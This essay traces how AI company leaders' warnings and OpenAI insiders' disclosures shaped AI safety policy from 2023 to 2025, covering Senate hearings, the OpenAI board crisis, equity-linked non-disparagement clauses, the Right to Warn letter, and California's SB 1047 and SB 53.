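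Altman's testimony probably shaped that plan, but ChatGPT had more to do with the hearing taking place. Fortune (2023) described how Blumenthal opened it with a recording of his own cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He also quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but evidently didn't take it as a warning about extinction, since he suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who was also testifying, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

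OpenAI had also lobbied over the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. In a September 2022 document, published by *Time* in June 2023, the company told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, though he said two days later that it had no plans to go. OpenAI's positions in the US and Europe are not strictly contradictory, because Altman had proposed licences only above a threshold of capability, and the company could argue that GPT-3 fell well below any sensible one. Still, OpenAI was asking for regulation in the US, where no bill existed, while trying to narrow an EU act that legislators were about to vote on.

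Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" (Tech Policy Press). Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about requiring government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A licence that an agency can withhold is a form of government approval, so he had reversed his position.

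Altman may have changed his position for honest reasons. Chinese laboratories had become much stronger by 2025, and someone who had grown more afraid of losing to China could reasonably want fewer delays. He also seems to have become less afraid of AI itself, since he wrote that June that living through the arrival of superintelligence would be "impressive but manageable". But the political risk had changed too. In 2023 a call for licences pleased the senators and would not affect OpenAI's business unless Congress acted. In 2025 Altman faced a Republican chairman and an administration that had both rejected such rules, and OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a delayed release.

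### What governments did

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect them from theft, report their limitations, and develop watermarks. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already released. The pause letter's signatories had asked for audits and watermarks, and Altman had told the Senate that he favoured external testing. But the White House had called in four of the chief executives on 4 May, before Altman testified or the extinction statement appeared, and Fortune attributed that meeting to wider public concern about what the new chatbots might do. In 2025, researchers who scored the companies that had signed the commitments found public evidence that they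 were keeping, on average, just over half of them. Most companies did worst on protecting models from theft.

President Biden went further with an executive order on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters. These requirements were close to the tracking of models and computing power that the pause signatories had requested, and the institute itself had suggested a limit based on computation.

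The rest of the order dealt largely with privacy, discrimination, workers and government use of AI. The administration had set out much of this in its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Builders and campaigners did have some access to Biden. Tristan Harris, who had signed the pause letter, was among the experts he met in San Francisco in June. But Bruce Reed, the White House official in charge of AI policy, told the Associated Press that Biden had been struck by fake images of himself and his dog, by voice cloning, and by a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Because Biden was also seeing what AI products could do, it is hard to say how much of the order to credit to the letters.

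Biden's order bound companies, but a new president could revoke it by signing another order. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for the reports but never finished it.

Britain's government changed its approach most visibly. On 29 March 2023, the day Kahn reported on the pause letter, it published a white paper that proposed no new AI law or regulator. Earlier that month it had announced a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to build up Britain's own capability and encourage businesses to use the technology. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a global summit on AI safety. In June he put Ian Hogarth, an AI investor who had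 recently published an essay calling for a slower race, in charge of the taskforce. It then began to focus on the dangers of the most advanced models.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "catastrophic" harm, but they accepted no binding duties. They also backed a regular international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, which continued into 2026. Later summits moved away from the original focus on safety. The one in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

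Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit to test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The American institute continued after Biden's order ended, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on commerce and national security. When the institutes were set up, neither had the power to block a release, and both relied on companies to give them access to models.

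Their work has nonetheless led to some product changes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after more than a dozen reports from the British institute. These changes are small compared with a six-month pause. They came more than two years after the letter, through organisations that the signatories had not specifically asked for.

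### Failure, or a subject that governments could discuss

The pause letter failed to achieve its main request. When the six months ran out, Marcus, who had signed it, said there had been "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" (Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023)). He added that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to being open about its training data. Congress did not adopt Altman's licences either. The reporting rule, the closest match to anything on the letter's second list, was no longer in effect by early 2025.

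The other reading is that the warnings made it respectable for governments to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Bengio took this view in the same collection, praising lawmakers for their "great openness to dialogue". The best evidence for it is that politicians cited the warnings. In April 2023 the members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter with their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, promised rules for general-purpose models, and called for a global summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September. Sunak quoted it in October in the speech announcing Britain's safety institute.

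The AI Act is also the main binding law from this period that has lasted. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. But the warnings were only partly responsible for the act. By early December 2022, after more than a year of negotiation, EU governments had agreed to include general-purpose AI in it, and they would have passed some version of it without any letter. Legislators then saw from ChatGPT why such models mattered.

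Sunak's case is stronger, because his government produced a plan for AI in March that included little about extinction, and by June he was organising a summit about the most extreme risks. ChatGPT was already famous when his officials wrote the plan, four months after its release, so it cannot easily explain the change by itself. GPT-4 and Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role in a new industry may also have contributed. But between March and June he had met three builders who were prepared to say their technology could be catastrophic, and he later quoted a statement all three had signed. ChatGPT probably ensured that governments would act on AI in 2023, and the builders' warnings helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

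## 2023 to 2025: OpenAI insiders and the right to speak out

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's profit-making arm, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person) benefits humanity. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples and did not mention safety, so it was not a public warning about AI, though it came from people whose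 role was to restrain the company.

Employees had little information, and they sided with Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They also alleged that the board had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever changed sides and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

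In Hirschman's terms, the employees made a very effective threat of exit against the people trying to hold the chief executive to account. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable. They also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But even without that motive, they had reason to back a leader they trusted against directors who would not explain themselves.

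In May 2024, Toner gave specific reasons for firing Altman. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She and McCauley also defended the decision in *The Economist* that month. They and Sutskever gave further evidence in 2026, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. Sutskever had spent a year collecting evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty and had put it into a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). McCauley doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business as the stakes for safety rose, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Altman blamed misunderstandings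 and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The directors did not give employees this evidence in 2023, though employees might have backed Altman anyway.

The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation. It ended in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company never published a report.

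### The promise of computing power

Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got close to the promised 20%, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

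The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation in which four people put the team's actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. The promised 20% referred only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if the company's total had quadrupled since then, the promised amount would have been 5% of the new total, and the team would still have received less than half of it. Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. One researcher said most of the team's chips were the company's oldest and worst. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for products that made money.

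Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's remaining employees he was counting on them to change its culture. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage of computing power had worsened after the board crisis, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for more. One said it had been bad from the start.

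Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers can learn more from a model that exists, but OpenAI had made the promise because it thought future systems might need different methods. Altman later described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the company, which is easier to meet and harder for outsiders to check.

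OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of its board 11 days after Leike's posts. Altman sat on the committee until September, when he left and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a model's release. Leike's criticism may have helped bring about this change to a company rule, but he had not asked for it and OpenAI did not credit him. The departures continued, and Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including a co-founder, John Schulman. Not all of them left in protest, and Schulman said OpenAI's leaders had supported his work on alignment.

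### The exit agreements

The clearest link between a disclosure and a change at OpenAI concerned the non-disparagement clause that the company had been asking departing employees to sign, which forbade them to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, quotes the wording. Anyone who signed had to refrain from "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, with no end date. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and could be liable for any damages if they broke the agreement. Outsiders could therefore easily assume that a former employee who said nothing was satisfied with the company.

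OpenAI enforced this through employees' shares. Start-up staff usually earn much of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. OpenAI's documents said that departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. People normally assume that a company can't take this back, just as it can't take back last year's salary. In at least two cases, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer.

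OpenAI could also apply pressure without taking the shares. Because it was a private company, employees could usually sell their shares only in occasional sales it arranged. One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future sales. He would still have owned the shares but might have been unable to sell them.

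Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates put the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes his reason, which was that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future". He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

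Kokotajlo eventually kept his equity, but he expected to lose it when he refused to sign. That is evidence of his sincerity, because an employee without serious concerns could have signed, kept the money and said nothing.

His comment spread quickly, and on 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Willison quotes her as saying that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and he invited worried former employees to contact him.

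Former employees had given Piper hundreds of pages of documents. On 22 May she published key ones, including company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity. His signature made his account harder to believe, though it does not prove that he lied, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but OpenAI was still sending out documents with the old terms at the end of April.

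Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract that same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI made a much broader concession, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released people from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

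This case meets the attribution checks better than Google's decision on Project Maven does. OpenAI withdrew the terms that Kokotajlo and Piper had exposed, and its executives apologised for those terms specifically. Angry staff added pressure, but they were angry about what the reporting had revealed. OpenAI had tied equity to silence since 2019 and dropped the practice six days after the first article, although it may well have already been planning to revise its paperwork. Altman's first apology left it to former employees to come forward, and OpenAI issued the general release only after Vox published the documents.

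OpenAI handled the release inconsistently. Some former employees received a formal release, while others learned only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One did not announce his release at first because he thought he still couldn't disclose that the agreement had existed. Scholl and his co-author estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but when the two published, only five signers had publicly reported being free of it. Piper was confident that the release was widespread and pointed out that most people who got the email hadn't commented. She is probably right, since people have many reasons not to discuss an old employment contract in public.

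The disclosure also affected a competitor. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

Former employees still had other reasons to be careful. One, by then at the AI evaluator METR, commented on Scholl's post that confidentiality agreements silenced people more than non-disparagement clauses did, because most useful criticism relies on things seen inside the company. The commenter also mentioned fear of losing research collaborations and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert.

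### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI (*New York Times*, quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many dangerous things an AI company could do were legal.

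They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets.
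4. Do not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the request about non-disparagement 12 days before the letter. Other companies have been less clear about non-disparagement. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on whether their agreements leave employees free to report safety concerns. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 in the edition available in January 2026, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero. A zero means the company had published no such protection, which does not prove that it silences employees.

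Progress on anonymous reporting is partial. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline, but the company had already opened it in April. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it said it had long had. AIWI found that in early 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full policy, although Anthropic had promised to do the same. AIWI also thought that OpenAI's process might not be independent enough of its lawyers and executives, and that its promise not to retaliate might not be legally binding. A hotline run by the company is also much less than the route to regulators and independent experts that the signatories had requested.

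Open criticism is the hardest principle to check from outside. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but made no specific commitment. Neel Nanda signed the letter while working at Google DeepMind and later led a research team there, so signing evidently did not end his career. But he is only one person, and he mainly criticized the industry's rules. William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, but he had left OpenAI that February.

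OpenAI did not accept the fourth principle. Its policy bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns through approved channels, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. It does not protect employees who take confidential information to a journalist. The company has a reasonable argument for this limit, since an employee may misjudge a risk, and publishing details of a model's weaknesses could help people who want to misuse it. But if the board and regulators both ignore a warning, an employee without this protection has to choose between staying quiet and risking a lawsuit.

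### From company rules to law

OpenAI could reverse its concessions on exit agreements, and other companies could introduce similar clauses. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that the company's agreements broke federal rules against stopping people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had dropped the penalties, and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked for details in August. The SEC had announced no action on the complaint by mid-2026.

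Grassley, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties in May 2025. The bill would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who report security vulnerabilities and certain other dangers in good faith. Companies also could not use a non-disclosure agreement or compulsory private arbitration to avoid a retaliation claim. An employee who won could receive double their lost pay, plus legal costs. The bill would provide much of the protection that the Right to Warn signatories thought federal law lacked. It was still before Congress in mid-2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

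California acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and its whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026. They apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which the law calls frontier developers. They cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works only on advertising would not be covered, even if he came across something alarming.

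A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The law sets a high bar for "catastrophic", which roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, but not proof. The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

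An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court to stop it while the case continues. She must first show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees, which makes suing more realistic for someone whose former employer has far more money.

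The Right to Warn signatories can claim some credit for these provisions. AIWI points out that the law drew on a report from experts Newsom had convened, and that the experts referred to the letter. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had also included whistleblower protections. But SB 53 would not have protected the disclosures that changed OpenAI's contracts, because Kokotajlo had already left when he wrote on a public forum, and Piper's sources gave their documents to a journalist. The law also doesn't protect an employee who tells the public that a company has broken a safety promise, as Leike did.

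### The fight over OpenAI's structure

Former employees also tried to preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, the arrangement that had allowed the board to dismiss Altman. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the enormous sums needed for AI development.

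Musk was already suing to stop OpenAI from abandoning its original mission. In April 2025, 12 former employees submitted a brief supporting his central argument, Fortune (2025) reported. They told the court that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI had used this structure to recruit them. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about what he knew of the exit agreements. At the time, Markov worked at Anthropic and Musk owned xAI, both competitors of OpenAI. OpenAI countersued Musk that week and accused him of trying to slow its business for his own benefit.

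Later that month, former employees joined academics and campaigners in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Appealing to them was better than appealing to the public because both had legal authority over the nonprofit.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The campaign continued because the details of that control still mattered. In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and insiders' accounts about the company's leadership and safety culture, as Nolan (2025) reported. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of the company. In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general required that the directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions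 and that the nonprofit's safety committee keep its power to halt a release.

The nonprofit formally kept control, as the former employees had asked, but OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits. Thezvi also quotes the *New Yorker*'s finding that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people oversaw the company and ran it. When OpenAI explained its reversal, it mentioned discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, but not its former staff. Both attorneys general had started examining the plan before the former employees wrote to them, and Musk's lawsuit and a coalition of California charities had added pressure. The insiders probably strengthened the case for keeping the nonprofit in control, but only the attorneys general could have stopped the deal.

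Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A related claim against Microsoft also failed. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* stresses that the jury decided only on timing. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the former employees were right that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

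## 2024 to 2025: what AI companies said and did about state safety laws

Congress never enacted the licensing that Altman had requested in 2023, so the first test of whether AI companies would accept binding safety rules came in a state legislature. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. It would have covered nearly all the leading American AI companies, some of whose executives had signed the extinction statement in May 2023.

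The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

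Each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the list of models covered. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

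### Where the companies stood

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August and reiterated its support for federal regulation. It warned that the bill could slow progress and lead companies to leave California, and said it preferred national rules to "a patchwork of state laws" (OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

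Kokotajlo and Saunders answered their former employer the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They warned that companies racing to build AGI might create systems that could carry out unprecedented cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. They also pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing it.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Meta's position was consistent with the views of its chief AI scientist, who had dismissed fears of extinction. Google's position is harder to reconcile with the extinction statement that Hassabis and Legg signed, although neither had asked for a law like this one.

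Musk wrote on 26 August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill, SB 1047, though he described the decision as "a tough call". The bill would have applied to his company xAI, so supporting it could have hurt his own business. But it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing.

Some employees publicly disagreed with their companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill. They thought the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

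In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, and asked for changes. Its main objection was that the state would enforce safety standards before anyone knew which ones worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company proposed that developers write and publish their own safety plans, and that the state punish those who lied about following them. It also proposed that a developer share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

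Wiener offered substantial amendments in response to Anthropic and others, and the committee passed them on 15 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for perjury. They also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Companies still had to report incidents within 72 hours, cloud providers still had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and contractors kept their whistleblower protections.

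Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom on behalf of Anthropic (2024) that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Although Anthropic had more influence on the text than any other builder whose requests are on record, he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

### The veto

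Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. Still, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

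These reasons would support a broader law. Yet exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for the largest companies. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be why he vetoed SB 1047. He probably cared more about what the bill would have required of companies, and about the AI industry, which he was proud to have in California. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

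Newsom did not cite any company's letter or any builder's warning. Besides the companies, the California Chamber of Commerce and several California Democrats in Congress had lobbied against the bill, and the Democrats' opposition made it politically easier for him to veto it.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on advanced AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, was also running an AI company and had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and accept independent evaluation. Wiener used it to write SB 53.

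The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, prevents theft and responds to incidents. The company chooses the standards but has to follow them. It can weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

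When it releases a new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Smaller companies that exceed the computing threshold publish only basic information, such as what the model is for.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
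|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models needing over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models needing over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
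| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |
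| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The two bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53, the theft itself counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. But SB 53 is easier to enforce in one way, because the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if no harm follows. The large fines in SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent threat.

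Legislators weakened SB 53 further before they passed it. To answer opponents, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The audits were close to what Newsom's experts had recommended. The experts had also advised against thresholds based on a company's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

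Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, just before the final votes, and was the only frontier AI company on the committee's list of supporters. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August it had urged Newsom to treat companies as meeting state requirements if they already followed comparable federal or European ones. The bill lets California accept federal rules in this way, but only for incident reports.

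The expert report deserves more credit for SB 53 than builders' support does. Legislators cited it in the law's opening findings, and it gave Newsom a way to sign an AI safety bill after vetoing one the year before. Builders influenced the law most through their companies' existing practices. Legislators noted in the same findings that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, a practice Anthropic started, and they made a version of it compulsory.

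SB 53 also contained several terms Anthropic had failed to get in 2024, including 15 days to report an incident, no new regulator, no duties for cloud providers and no whistleblower protection for contractors. Other businesses had also wanted a weaker bill, so Anthropic may not have been responsible for any of these terms.

But SB 53 lacks the stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes, that Anthropic had called essential. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own rules, but it does not penalize companies whose rules are weak. Anthropic presumably decided that a modest law was better than another veto.

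### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had worked at the data company Palantir, wrote it with the state senator Andrew Gounardes. It was stricter than SB 53, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad, though the company took no official position.

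New York's governors can negotiate amendments before signing a bill (MultiState, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed this one in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it only after most of the costly provisions had been removed.

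### The attempt to bar state laws

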